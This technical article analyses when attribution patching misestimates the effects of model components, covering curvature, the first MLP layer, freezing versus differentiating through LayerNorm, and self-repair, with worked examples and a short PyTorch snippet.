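Zhang and Wang found no official code and wrote their own version of the combined method, which lowered the median head error in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.9%. This result is weak evidence about the original method. They describe GradDrop as suppressing the gradient from components whose activation region changes under the patch, whereas Kramár and colleagues block each layer in turn. They also scored head outputs, while the original correction for saturated attention applies only to queries and keys.

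For the same reason, this correction does not fix the score of a residual stream. The gradient at the stream still passes through the saturated attention weights in every later layer. GradDrop could in principle be applied to a stream, but Kramár and colleagues tested neither correction on sites that large. They recommend considering ordinary activation patching for whole layers.

### Plateaus in the residual stream

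The output of a whole model can behave like the sigmoid that describes one attention weight. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports how a model's output changed as its residual stream after the first layer was moved gradually from one prompt's values to another's. The output hardly changed over long stretches, the stable regions, then changed sharply at a boundary, and there was typically only one boundary between two prompts. Models with random weights had no stable regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training.

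An early residual-stream patch moves the activation in the same way. If the base activation lies well inside a stable region, the gradient there is close to zero, and so is the estimated effect. But the exact effect may be large if the source activation lies across a boundary. Attribution patching then gives a false negative, and the gradient contains almost no information about how far away the boundary is.

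For example, suppose the metric rises from 0 to 1 along the patch as σ(20(*t* − ½)), where σ is the sigmoid and *t* runs from 0 at the base to 1 at the source. The curve is nearly flat for the first third, rises steeply around the midpoint and then flattens again. The slope at the base gives an estimated effect of 0.0009. Adding the curvature term of 0.009 brings the estimate to only about 1% of the true change. However, the curvature term is about ten times the first-order estimate, so a reliability score based on that ratio would flag the site.

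It is unclear how often this happens in attribution patching. The prompts in a patching experiment usually differ by one token, and both may fall in the same region, so there would be no large effect to miss. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* measures changes in the output as a whole, while a logit difference between two names could change steadily within a region. If most residual-stream patches started on a flat plateau and crossed a boundary, the median relative error would be close to 100%, well above the 42% to 45% that Zhang and Wang measured. Those measurements come from two small models, though. If boundaries are sharper in larger models, scores for early residual streams could be less accurate there, and no comparable figures exist for those models.

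The same experiments show that counting the neurons that switch on or off is a poor way to judge whether a patch is too large for a linear estimate. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the MLP layers (units that control how much of a signal passes through) changed sign while the activation crossed a single boundary. Most of these changes evidently had little effect on the output.

### Where the curvature comes from

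Zhang and Wang argue that the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and much less from the nonlinearity at the patched component. If so, correcting one component at a time, as Kramár and colleagues do for attention, could never remove most of it.

The evidence comes from patching single neurons at their input *z*, before the nonlinear function *f*. Across three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to *z*, which depends on the whole network, was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, *f*″(*z*). The correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using *f*″(*z*) alone to correct the estimates gave errors of more than 750%.

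But this comparison leaves out a factor. By the chain rule, the whole-network curvature is

d²M/d*z*² = M′ · *f*″(*z*) + M″ · *f*′(*z*)²,

where M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The first term is the neuron's own curvature, scaled by how strongly its output affects the metric. The second comes from the network downstream. Zhang and Wang compared the total with *f*″(*z*) without the factor M′.

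If everything downstream of the neuron were linear, M″ would be zero and all of the curvature would come from the neuron itself. The ratio of whole-network to local curvature would still differ from neuron to neuron, because M′ does, and the correlation could still be close to zero. An average M′ between 2 and 66 would reproduce the reported ratios without any downstream curvature, but M′ is not reported, so we don't know whether it is that large. Leaving out M′ could also explain why the correction failed. The quantity ½*f*″(*z*)δ² approximates the error in the neuron's output, and it has to be multiplied by M′ to estimate the error in the metric.

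Zhang and Wang's own error figures provide a better test. Kramár and colleagues point out that replacing a neuron's input with its source value has the same exact effect as replacing its output, because the rest of the network receives the same number either way. The two estimates differ only in whether the gradient passes through the neuron's nonlinear function, *f*. In both Pythia models, the median error was about 35% for inputs and only 4% to 6% for outputs. The input and output samples were the same size in Pythia-2.8B but not in Pythia-410M, so the Pythia-410M samples did not contain exactly the same neurons. For single neurons, then, most of the error comes from *f*, which is the opposite of what Zhang and Wang conclude.

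Unlike an MLP neuron, a residual stream is a sum with no nonlinear function of its own, so all of its curvature comes from the layers that read it. The claim that the downstream network dominates is therefore true of streams by definition, and the neuron experiment adds no support for it. The claim also leaves open which later components are responsible, since "downstream" covers every attention layer, MLP neuron and LayerNorm that the patch passes through.

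Much of the error for a residual stream may arise in the first few MLP layers after the patch. Patching a neuron's input moves that input the full distance between its values in the base and source runs. Patching a whole residual stream moves the inputs of all the neurons that read it next by close to their full distances, while patching one head moves them only by that head's share of the distance. The median errors in GPT-2 Small fit this pattern, at 32.8% for neuron inputs, 42.1% for residual streams and 5.1% for heads.

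A researcher could test this by patching the stream, computing the next block exactly and using the gradient only after that block. If the error dropped sharply, most of the curvature would be in that block. Zhang and Wang report no such test, and each of their curvature figures combines all the later layers.

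## Scoring the first MLP layers

In Nanda's test on GPT-2 Small, the first MLP was the only one that attribution patching estimated poorly. Something other than depth probably sets it apart. A patch to its output passes through almost the whole network before it affects the metric, but a patch to the second MLP's output passes through nearly as much, and depth alone would make the errors shrink gradually from layer to layer.

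### An extended token embedding

Nanda suspects that the first MLP in GPT-2 Small works as an extension of the token embedding. Later layers read its output where one would expect them to read the embedding. He connects this to the model's use of the same matrix to embed input tokens and to turn the final vector into logits (tied embeddings).

Tied embeddings restrict what a model can predict from the embedding alone. Ignoring LayerNorm, the logit for token B after token A would be the dot product of their embeddings. Dot products are symmetric, so " Obama" after " Barack" would get the same logit as " Barack" after " Obama". A vector's dot product with itself also tends to be large, which would push the model to repeat the current token. An MLP that turns each embedding into a different vector for later layers to use avoids both problems.

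*Copy Suppression* (2023), which analyses a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, directly tests whether the model still needs the raw embedding after the first MLP. It subtracts each token's embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP adds its output. On 3,000 web documents, the average loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) fell very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Some heads may still use the raw embedding, since gains elsewhere, such as a weaker tendency to repeat the current word, could offset the harm of removing it.

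The head L10H7 lowers the logit of a word the model is about to copy from earlier in the prompt. In the IOI task, it attends to one name more than the other, and most of that preference comes from the first MLP's output at the names' positions. So a head in the eleventh of 12 blocks still identifies names largely by what the first block added to the residual stream. The head also uses information beyond the token's identity. Reducing its key input to the part that depends only on the token lowered its attention on important words by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21.

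Ablation experiments, which remove a component and measure the damage, also show that the first MLP is unusually important in GPT-2 Small:

- On IOI, Wang and colleagues found that removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the model preferred the wrong name. Removing any other single MLP had little effect, but removing all the others together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, about as low as removing the first one alone.
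- *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) looks for small groups of weights that compute whether a noun is singular or plural. Of all the model's components, removing such a group did the most damage in the first MLP.
- *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) covers tasks such as continuing a list of numbers or months. The first and tenth MLPs were both highly important, and the explanation offered for the first is that it acts as a "further embedding".

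None of this shows that a linear estimate has to fail. The tenth MLP also matters a great deal for sequences, and it seems to do something quite different from the first, since the next item in the sequence usually first appears there. The IOI ablations also weaken Nanda's comparison between the first MLP and the rest. If the other MLPs hardly matter individually, their exact effects are probably small, and errors in estimating them would be hard to see on his scatter plot. The first MLP may stand out partly because it is the only one with a large effect to estimate. Scoring the first and tenth MLPs on a sequence task would be a fairer comparison.

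The extended-embedding account explains what a patch to the first MLP's output contains. If later layers identify a token by this output, replacing it at the position of the second name is nearly the same as changing the name in the prompt. The old name's raw embedding is still in the residual stream, but little downstream depends on it. Attribution patching therefore has to estimate the effect of substituting one word for another from the gradient.

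### No token halfway between two names

Nanda suggests why a linear estimate could fail for such a substitution. GPT-2 Small has only about 50,000 tokens, so he expects the embedding to have a discrete structure. Training shapes the model's behaviour at the vectors that represent tokens, but the point halfway between " John" and " Mary" represents no token and never occurs in training.

Suppose that the second name is " Mary" in the base run, where the metric is −3, and " John" in the source run, where it is 3. Let *t* be the fraction of the way from the base activation to the source activation, and suppose that the metric follows the curve

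M(*t*) = −3 + 6*t* + *c* · *t*(1 − *t*).

The last term is zero at both ends, so the model gives the same answers on both prompts whatever the value of *c*, and the exact effect is always 6. But attribution patching uses only the slope at the base, which is 6 + *c*. The estimated effect is correct if *c* is 0, double the exact effect if *c* is 6, and zero if *c* is −6. If *c* is −12, the estimate is −6, the right size but the wrong sign. Training on these two prompts constrains only the ends of the curve, so it doesn't determine *c*.

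The slope can also vary at a middle MLP, but probably less freely. A middle layer's output at the second name depends on the whole sentence up to that point, so different sentences produce many nearby values. Training has to make the model behave sensibly at all of them, which constrains the slope.

In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP can produce different vectors for the same token, such as " John", because it also receives the position embedding and whatever the first attention layer has gathered from earlier words. The argument holds exactly for the Pythia models, where the attention and MLP layers in each block read the same input and position enters only inside the attention heads. The first MLP therefore produces the same vector every time a given token appears. Its scores are also poor, both in Pythia-70M and in the *RelP* tests on Pythia-410M.

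The stable regions described earlier, where the output barely changes and then switches sharply, also suggest a discrete structure. But related tokens tend to have similar vectors. *Copy Suppression* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.52 for pairs such as " prison" and " prisons". Some directions may therefore have a consistent meaning, such as singular to plural, and a patch along one of them could be easier to estimate than a swap between unrelated words.

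Nanda offers the discreteness argument as a guess and does not measure the metric at points between two tokens. Anyone can do this for a pair of prompts by replacing the first MLP's output with about ten mixtures of its base and source values and plotting the metric against the proportion of the source value. If the points lie on a straight line, the argument does not apply to that pair.

### Share of the residual stream

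After the first block, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding, the first attention layer's output and the first MLP's output. If all three had the same length and were at right angles to each other, the MLP's output would be 1/√3, or 0.58, times as long as the stream. After six blocks the stream has 13 terms, and on the same assumptions the sixth MLP's output would be only 0.28 times as long. Replacing the first MLP's output therefore changes the next layer's input much more than replacing a middle MLP's output does.

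This difference shrinks as other layers add to the stream. L3H0, a head in the fourth block that detects repeated tokens, reads a sum of seven terms, and the first MLP's share of that sum is 0.38. By the seventh block, the first and sixth MLPs have equal shares. Size can therefore explain large errors in the first few layers that read the patch, but not in later heads such as L10H7.

Real layers write outputs of different lengths, so these shares are only a rough guide. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* measures the stream's length in GPT-2 Medium. At the first token of a prompt, the length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in the fourth layer, and it is typically close to ten times the length at other positions. A patch of length 50 there would be 10% as long as the stream before the jump and 1.4% as long after it.

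The first token is a special case because many heads attend to it regardless of its content. It is also the same in both prompts in most patching experiments, so there is nothing to patch. The first MLP's share has to be measured at the position where a name changes, and the length of the first token's residual stream vector is a poor guide to that position.

Some evidence also suggests that size is not the main cause. Relative size matters largely because LayerNorm rescales the stream, but residual-stream scores did not improve in the GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. That experiment did not cover MLP outputs, though, and a large patch can still push attention scores and neurons far from their base values without rescaling.

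### Depth

Every nonlinearity after the first block can make the metric respond nonlinearly to a patch at the first MLP. The best evidence that depth matters comes from Zhang and Wang's estimates of L₃ for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The median L₃ was far lower in the middle layers than in the first layer, and it fell further, to 0.0001, in the last. They attribute the fall to the shorter path from later layers to the output.

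Depth may not be the whole explanation even here. L₃ has already fallen by a factor of 30 to 65 at a middle layer, although about half the network still lies ahead. Growth in the residual stream's norm could produce much of that fall. If later layers respond only to changes relative to the norm, quadrupling it divides the third derivative by 4³, or 64. Zhang and Wang measured L₃ per unit of absolute distance, so their figures mix the effects of depth and norm.

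Gemma-2-2B's median L₃ stayed between 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout, even though the model has 26 layers, more than twice as many as GPT-2 Small, and depth should therefore matter at least as much. Isolated high values appeared in the fourth and eighth layers. Zhang and Wang suggest that Gemma's design spreads nonlinearity more evenly across layers, and they mention its gated MLPs and grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. They did not test either feature separately, and the two models also differ in size, training data and normalisation.

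### Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The Pythia models have separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so their first MLP has no symmetry to break. It still gets poor scores, so the problem doesn't require tied embeddings. Nanda's description of the first MLP as an extended embedding may still hold for these models, but for a different reason than the one he gives. The layer's only input is the current token, and it can prepare a more useful version of that token for later layers.

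Llama, Gemma and Qwen also differ from GPT-2 and Pythia in using RMSNorm and gated MLPs. RMSNorm skips LayerNorm's centring step but still divides by the vector's size, so it should cause much the same errors. A gated MLP multiplies two functions of the same input. Even if both functions were linear, their product would not be, and the gradient would leave out the extra effect of both changing at once.

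Every later block contains such products, so a gated model could have larger errors for any site that changes the MLPs' inputs a lot. The high median error for whole MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-1.5B is consistent with this, but Zhang and Wang pooled all the layers, so we can't tell whether the first MLP has larger errors than the others. They scored attention heads in Gemma and Llama, and Zhang and colleagues scored single neurons in Gemma-2-9B and two Qwen3 models. None of these experiments isolates the output of the first MLP, so the accuracy of attribution patching there is still unknown for gated models.

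### The whole layer and its neurons

The first MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. If they all contributed equally and at right angles to each other, patching one would change the residual stream by about 1/55 as much as patching the whole layer. A neuron's score can therefore be accurate even when the layer's score is not. Median errors for neuron outputs were low in the Pythia models, although those figures also combine all layers.

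Splitting the layer into neurons does not make its total score more accurate, because the neurons' estimated effects add up to the same total. The error in that total is the sum of the individual neurons' errors plus the effect of neurons changing together, which involves about 4.7 million pairs.

Zhang and colleagues found that on a single prompt many of the individual errors have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling. If each neuron's estimate is too low by 0.0005, no single error is noticeable, but the layer's total score is too low by about 1.5. That is a quarter of the full change when a metric runs from −3 to 3. If the signs were random, the total error would typically be only about 0.03.

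In Pythia-70M, attribution patching still scored the first MLP's output inaccurately after a sparse autoencoder had split it into features, so smaller patches did not solve the problem. A single feature can still be a large part of the output, but if size were the only cause, the split should have helped. The result fits better with the discreteness argument, since a feature that responds to " John" may switch fully on or off when the name changes. A low score for a single feature of the first MLP is therefore weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

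## Handling LayerNorm: differentiate through it or hold it fixed

A patch to any part of the network passes through at least one LayerNorm before it reaches the output. LayerNorm centres the stream, divides it by its standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Only the division is nonlinear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* explains that a researcher can merge the other steps into the neighbouring weight matrices.

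When computing attribution scores, standard software by default differentiates through LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation σ, as it would for any other operation. Frozen normalisation instead treats σ as a constant taken from the base run, so no gradient flows through it.

### What the derivative leaves out

Once the stream vector *x* is centred, σ is proportional to its length. Dividing by σ therefore gives, up to a constant factor, *x*/|*x*|, a vector of length 1 that points the same way as *x*.

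Now add a small patch δ. The numerator gains δ, while the length grows by the part of δ that points along *x*, which is x̂ · δ, where x̂ stands for *x*/|*x*|. To first order, the two changes together give

change in *x*/|*x*| ≈ (δ − (x̂ · δ) x̂) / |*x*|.

The expression in brackets is δ with its component along *x* removed, so the derivative drops the part of the patch parallel to the stream and only rescales the rest. This is right for a tiny patch, since making a vector longer does not change its direction.

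If *x* = (3, 4), which has length 5, and δ = (1, 0), then the component of δ along *x* is (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it from δ leaves (0.64, −0.48), and dividing by 5 gives an estimated change of (0.128, −0.096). The normalised vector actually moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.707, 0.707), a change of (0.107, −0.093), so the estimate is close. Holding the divisor fixed gives an estimate of δ/5 = (0.2, 0), which is much worse.

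Nanda expects the deleted component to matter little for small patches. Two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles (in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, their cosine is typically about 0.04), so a small patch usually has almost no parallel part to delete. A whole-stream patch is different because δ is the source stream minus the base stream, so it contains the vector that the derivative projects out.

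### Working through the last layer

The effect is easiest to calculate for the residual stream after the last block, where only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding remain. The logit difference is then the dot product of the normalised stream with a fixed direction, the unembedding vector for " Mary" minus the one for " John". Let *B* be the logit difference in the base run, *S* the logit difference in the source run, and θ the angle between the two streams. Suppose for now that the streams have the same length.

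The exact effect of the patch is *S* − *B*. For the estimate, the derivative removes from δ everything parallel to the base stream. What remains is the source stream minus cos θ times the base stream, so

estimated effect = *S* − *B* cos θ.

The estimate therefore differs from the exact effect by *B*(1 − cos θ).

If the patch flips the answer, with *B* = −3 and *S* = 3, the exact effect is 6 and the estimate is 3 + 3 cos θ. The estimate divided by the exact effect is

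(1 + cos θ) / 2.

The estimate is 5.7, or 95% of the true effect, at a cosine of 0.9, and 3.6, or 60%, at a cosine of 0.2. It falls short because a patch that turns the stream without lengthening it has to remove some of the old direction. Removing evidence for " John" is part of how the patch favours " Mary", but the derivative omits it.

The error can also go the other way. If *B* is 3, *S* is 2 and the cosine is 0.5, the exact effect is −1, but the estimate is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which has the wrong sign. If *B* is zero, the estimate is correct at any angle. (LayerNorm's learned bias adds a constant to the logit difference, and *B* excludes it. With the bias of about 1 logit towards " John" that Nanda found, a measured difference of −4 means that *B* is −3.)

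The size of *B* matters as much as the angle. A single logit is often large in both runs and changes only slightly. If it rises from 20 to 21 and the cosine is 0.95, the estimate is 21 − 19 = 2, twice the exact effect. A logit difference close to zero in the base run would have almost no error from this source.

Adding the curvature term does not help when the answer flips. The straight line between two streams of equal length passes closer to the origin than either end, so the streams along it are shorter and the metric changes fastest in the middle. The curvature at the base captures the early steepening but not the later flattening. Adding the term moves the estimate from 95% of the true effect to 109% at a cosine of 0.9, and from 60% to 132% at 0.2.

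### Errors with a frozen divisor

Frozen normalisation keeps the whole patch and divides it by the base stream's length. If the source stream has the same length, this is exact at the last layer, whatever the angle between the two streams. If the lengths differ, the estimate of the normalised source stream has the right direction but the wrong length.

Let *r* be the length of the source stream divided by that of the base stream. Choose coordinates in which the base stream is (1, 0) and the source stream is (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ). The true normalised source stream is (cos θ, sin θ). With a frozen divisor, the estimate is (*r* cos θ, *r* sin θ), so its distance from the true vector is

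frozen error = |*r* − 1|.

Differentiating gives an estimate of (1, *r* sin θ), since the derivative allows no movement along the base stream. That is off by 1 − cos θ in one direction and (*r* − 1) sin θ in the other, so

differentiated error = √((1 − cos θ)² + (*r* − 1)² sin² θ).

Kramár and colleagues analyse the same case in an appendix on residual-stream sites, using a toy model that only normalises its input. In their geometric description, the exact calculation projects the source stream onto the unit sphere, differentiating projects it onto the sphere's tangent plane at the base stream, and freezing leaves it where it is. Substituting the source stream's coordinates, *x* = *r* cos θ and *y* = *r* sin θ, into their formulas gives the two expressions above.

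| Source stream compared with base stream | Frozen error | Differentiated error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same length, cosine 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Same length, cosine 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 20% longer, same direction | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20% longer, cosine 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 20% longer, cosine 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

Comparing the two formulas shows when freezing has the smaller error. For a positive cosine, the condition simplifies to

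|*r* − 1| < 1/cos θ − 1.

At a cosine of 0.99, freezing is better only if the streams' lengths differ by less than 1%. This limit rises to 11% at a cosine of 0.9, 25% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.5. Below 0.5, a shorter source stream can never exceed the limit, so freezing is worse only if the source stream is much longer than the base stream. Kramár and colleagues also report that freezing is always better below a cosine of ½, except in "weird cases" where *x* is greater than 1. The formulas give one more exception, when the source stream points partly backwards and is more than three times as long as the base stream, but real patches are unlikely to look like that.

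Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing LayerNorm should help with whole residual streams, which may point in quite different directions but have similar lengths. They did not test this on a real model.

### Small patches

For heads and neurons, they expect freezing LayerNorm to be unhelpful in general. Here the base stream should be compared with the stream after the patch, which is only slightly different. If a patch is a tenth as long as the stream and at 60 degrees to it, the error is 0.054 with LayerNorm frozen and 0.006 when differentiating through it. Halving the patch's length roughly halves the frozen error but quarters the differentiated error. So for any patch with a component parallel to the stream, differentiating is more accurate once the patch is short enough.

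But the two estimates differ only by that parallel part, so a patch at right angles to the stream gets the same score from both. Freezing could be better for one common kind of small patch, replacing a head's output. Suppose the head's old and new outputs have the same length and are at right angles to each other and to everything else in the stream. Swapping them doesn't change the stream's length, so the frozen estimate is exact at the last layer. Real head outputs don't meet these conditions exactly, so the better choice for heads depends on how much their patches change the stream's length. If a patch is a tenth as long as the stream, neither error can be much above 0.1, so the choice matters less than it does for whole streams.

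A smaller error in the normalised vector does not guarantee a better score either, because the metric depends on only one direction of that vector. In the table row with a source stream 20% longer at a cosine of 0.9, if the logit difference flips from −3 to 3, freezing estimates an effect of 6.6 and differentiating estimates 6.84. The true effect is 6, so freezing is closer even though its vector error is larger.

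### Freezing in practice

In PyTorch, freezing takes one change to the LayerNorm code, which is to detach the divisor from the gradient computation:

```python
centred = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
scale = (centred.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()
normed = centred / scale.detach()
```

RMSNorm does not need the first line. Nanda gives an alternative for TransformerLens, his library for studying model internals. Without changing the model's code, the researcher saves every LayerNorm divisor from the base run (stored as `hook_scale`), then runs the base prompt again with the saved values patched in. Both methods change only the gradient, not the model's output.

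To check that the freeze is working, one can compute the dot product of the final residual stream with the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that stream. The result is *B* if the divisor is frozen. If the gradient flows through the divisor, the result is almost exactly zero, because lengthening the stream doesn't change the output.

Activation patching, which gives the exact effects used for comparison, still needs a normal LayerNorm. If the patched run reused the base run's saved divisors, it would no longer measure what the real model does, and the estimates made with frozen divisors would look more accurate than they are.

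Freezing is standard in some related methods. Direct logit attribution measures how much a component's output adds to a logit directly, without passing through later layers. It divides the output by the saved divisor and multiplies the result by the unembedding. With the divisor fixed, the components' contributions add up to the logit (apart from constant biases), which would not be true if each component could change the scale of the others. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* calls a constant divisor the most common approach in work that splits models into sparse features. Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing method also fixes the divisors and attention patterns at their values on the prompt under study.

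### Self-repair through the divisor

Holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed hides any effect that comes from changing the length of the residual stream. One example is self-repair, in which the rest of the model partly compensates for a removed component. If removing the component shortens the stream, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left.

Suppose the residual stream after the last block is (6, 8), with length 10, and the logit difference is ten times the first entry of the normalised vector, so it is 6. A head in the last block contributes 3 to the first entry. Removing its output leaves (3, 8), with length 8.54, and the logit difference falls to 3.51, so the exact effect is a drop of 2.49. Holding the divisor fixed at 10 gives an estimated drop of 3, about 20% too high, because it ignores how the smaller divisor scales up the remaining components. Differentiating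 through LayerNorm gives 1.92, about 23% too low, because it extrapolates from the start of the patch, where this scaling offsets the largest share of the direct loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) confirmed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this happens in real models. They replaced the outputs of heads in Pythia-160M with values from other text and compared the final LayerNorm's divisor before and after. Their clearest case is L11H10, a head in the last attention layer. Because the attention and MLP layers in a Pythia block run in parallel, no later head or MLP receives this head's output, so any repair must come from the final LayerNorm.

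Freezing the normalisation can still be a deliberate choice. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) freeze the divisor because they think the compensation makes a component look less important than it is. Activation patching includes the compensation, so omitting it is an error when the goal is to predict activation patching results, but the frozen score may be preferable for measuring what the component itself contributes. *RelP* also changes how the gradient passes through normalisation.

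### Neurons that act only through the divisor

Some neurons work mainly by changing the divisor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer that write mostly in directions the unembedding hardly reads (its effective null space). Such a neuron has little direct effect on any logit, but it increases the norm of the residual stream. The final LayerNorm then shrinks everything else, the logits move closer together, and the model becomes less confident.

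To find these neurons, they calculated what share of each neuron's output weights lies in the null space. They also measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm, as one minus the ratio of its direct effect to its total effect. The neurons with the largest shares in the null space had the largest effects through LayerNorm. They found such neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B.

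Removing LayerNorm's division is a stronger test. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* identifies three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium and replaces each one's activation with its average over a dataset. This made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on a version without the division. That version was also more confident overall, with the average entropy of its predictions (a measure of uncertainty) falling from 2.86 to 2.53. The paper suggests that the loss of these neurons is only part of the reason.

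An ideal confidence neuron in the last layer scores zero when LayerNorm is held fixed, because its output doesn't change the logit difference directly and the gradient doesn't pass through the divisor. Differentiating through LayerNorm doesn't always find the neuron either. For example, if the earlier stream (6, 8) has a third dimension that the unembedding doesn't read, and the neuron writes 7.5 there, the stream's length goes from 10 to 12.5 and the logit difference falls from 6 to 4.8.

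- If the neuron is off in the base run and on in the source run, the exact effect is −1.2. The patch is at right angles to the base stream, so its length does not change to first order, and the differentiated estimate is zero.
- If the neuron is on in the base run and off in the source run, the exact effect is 1.2. The patch now has a part parallel to the stream, and the differentiated estimate is 1.73.

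In this example, both methods would miss a neuron that switches on. For a neuron that switches off, differentiating through LayerNorm gives a score that is 44% too high, and freezing it gives zero. A researcher looking for confidence neurons should therefore differentiate through LayerNorm and take the gradient on the run where the neurons are active, or use activation patching.

Nanda considers freezing LayerNorm principled if the model does not use its nonlinearity to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does, but he left open whether models use it this way. The confidence neurons show that they do, at least in the last layer. But a logit difference between two names depends less on overall confidence than a probability does, so a score computed with LayerNorm frozen may be good enough to tell which name a component favours.

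### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

These formulas describe LayerNorm on its own and don't show how much of the error in real residual-stream scores comes from it. Nanda, whose estimates were poor even close to the output, concluded that LayerNorm "completely breaks things" for large patches. Zhang and Wang take nearly the opposite view, listing LayerNorm "in its operating regime" among the linear parts of the network, along with the additions to the residual stream and the unembedding. That is reasonable for a head whose patch barely changes the stream's direction, but at a cosine of 0.2, LayerNorm alone makes the estimate 40% too low when the answer flips.

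If LayerNorm were the main cause, removing it should make the scores much better. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* does this in GPT-2 by replacing the divisor with a constant, its average over many tokens, in one LayerNorm at a time, and training the model a little after each replacement. GPT-2 Small needed 300 training steps of about half a million tokens each. The model works almost as well without the division. On held-out text from the dataset used for this training, its loss was 3.08, compared with 3.10 for the original model and 3.01 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

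The attribution test used 480 IOI prompts with different names, places and objects. The site was the residual stream before each block, at every token position, and the metric was a normalised logit difference. For each layer, the comparison sums the absolute errors over all positions in the control model and subtracts the same sum for the model without LayerNorm, so a positive result means that removing LayerNorm helped. The mean over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. Removing LayerNorm therefore made the estimates slightly worse on average, but by too little to distinguish from no change.

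On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the information reaches the last position around layers 7 and 8. At about four of the 12 tested layers, therefore, nearly the whole effect sits at the last position and most of the network has already run. If the base and source streams there had a cosine of 0.2, and the final LayerNorm were the main source of error, the last-layer formula implies that removing that LayerNorm should have improved each of those four layers by about 0.4, on a scale where the full effect is 1. The average improvement over all 12 layers would then be about 0.13. The observed average is −0.026, with a standard error of roughly 0.024 if the layers count as independent, so an average improvement of 0.13 is hard to reconcile with the data.

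At a cosine of 0.9, by contrast, the improvement would be about 0.05 in each of the four layers and 0.017 on average, which is too small for this test to detect. A high cosine is plausible because the two prompts in an IOI pair are nearly identical. But the angles are not reported, and LayerNorm may still cause large errors on prompts that differ more.

### Why one error vanished and the other did not

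In the same experiments, removing LayerNorm eliminated the error in direct logit attribution. The test compared each attention head's score in GPT-2 Small with its exact direct effect, the change in the correct token's logit when the head's output is subtracted from the final residual stream. On 1,000 sequences of general text, the average absolute error, as a percentage of the average size of the effect, was 49% in the original model, 58% in the control model and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

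The 0% follows from algebra, because direct logit attribution starts at the final residual stream, and the final LayerNorm is the only nonlinear step between there and the logits. With a constant divisor, the score and the exact direct effect are the same formula. A residual-stream patch before block 1, or even block 12, still passes through at least one attention layer and one MLP layer, whose nonlinearities remain when LayerNorm is removed. So both results can hold if those layers cause most of the error in residual-stream scores.

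The two tests also measure different errors. The 49% for direct logit attribution is the error from freezing the divisor, while the attribution-patching test measures the error from differentiating through LayerNorm. At the last layer, freezing causes an error of (*r* − 1)*S* in the metric, which depends on how much the stream's length changes. For streams of equal length, the error from differentiating depends on the angle between them.

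The 49% would probably look less bad if the test had scored a logit difference instead of single logits. If removing a head shortens the stream by 1%, a frozen estimate is off by 0.3 for a logit of 30 but by 0.03 for a logit difference of 3. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how accurate frozen scores would be on IOI. It does show that freezing can fail badly for single heads, the kind of small site for which Kramár and colleagues advise against freezing.

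The attribution result is tentative for other reasons too. It covers one task in one small model, and averaging over layers could hide improvements in some and deterioration in others. The model without LayerNorm also has different weights from the original, and the extra training may have changed more than the divisor. The study examined this in GPT-2 Medium, where the share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell from 55% to 45%. Removing LayerNorm could also create new errors. Without the division, a patch that lengthens the stream also enlarges the inputs to every later attention and MLP layer, which could push them further from their base values. These errors would partly cancel any improvement at the final LayerNorm.

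The tested sites also omit the stream after the last block, where LayerNorm's effect would be easiest to isolate. The final LayerNorm is the only nonlinearity between that stream and the logits, so any error in the estimated logit difference must come from it. A researcher can measure this error without changing the model's weights by patching the stream at the last position and comparing the exact effect with both the frozen and the differentiated estimates. The researcher can also predict both errors in advance from *r* and cos θ, which can be computed from the saved streams. If the errors are small at this site but large one block earlier, the last block's attention and MLP layers are responsible, and freezing the final divisor will not correct the score.

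## Checking which scores can be trusted

### Adding up a layer's scores

The cheapest check needs no runs beyond those that produced the scores. Every layer reads its input from the residual stream, so replacing the stream at every position of one layer with its source values makes the rest of the base run identical to the source run. The exact effect of this patch is therefore the metric in the source run minus the metric in the base run, and the researcher already has both. The estimated effect is the sum of that layer's residual-stream scores over all positions. If the sum is far from the known difference, the linear estimate fails for that layer. (The prompts must have the same number of tokens, and the metric must compare the same two answers in both runs.)

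The table below uses invented numbers for a 12-block model on an IOI pair. The metric is −3 in the base run and 3 in the source run, so every sum should be 6.

| Residual stream | Second name | Positions in between | Last position | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before block 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Before block 5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Before block 9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| After block 12 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

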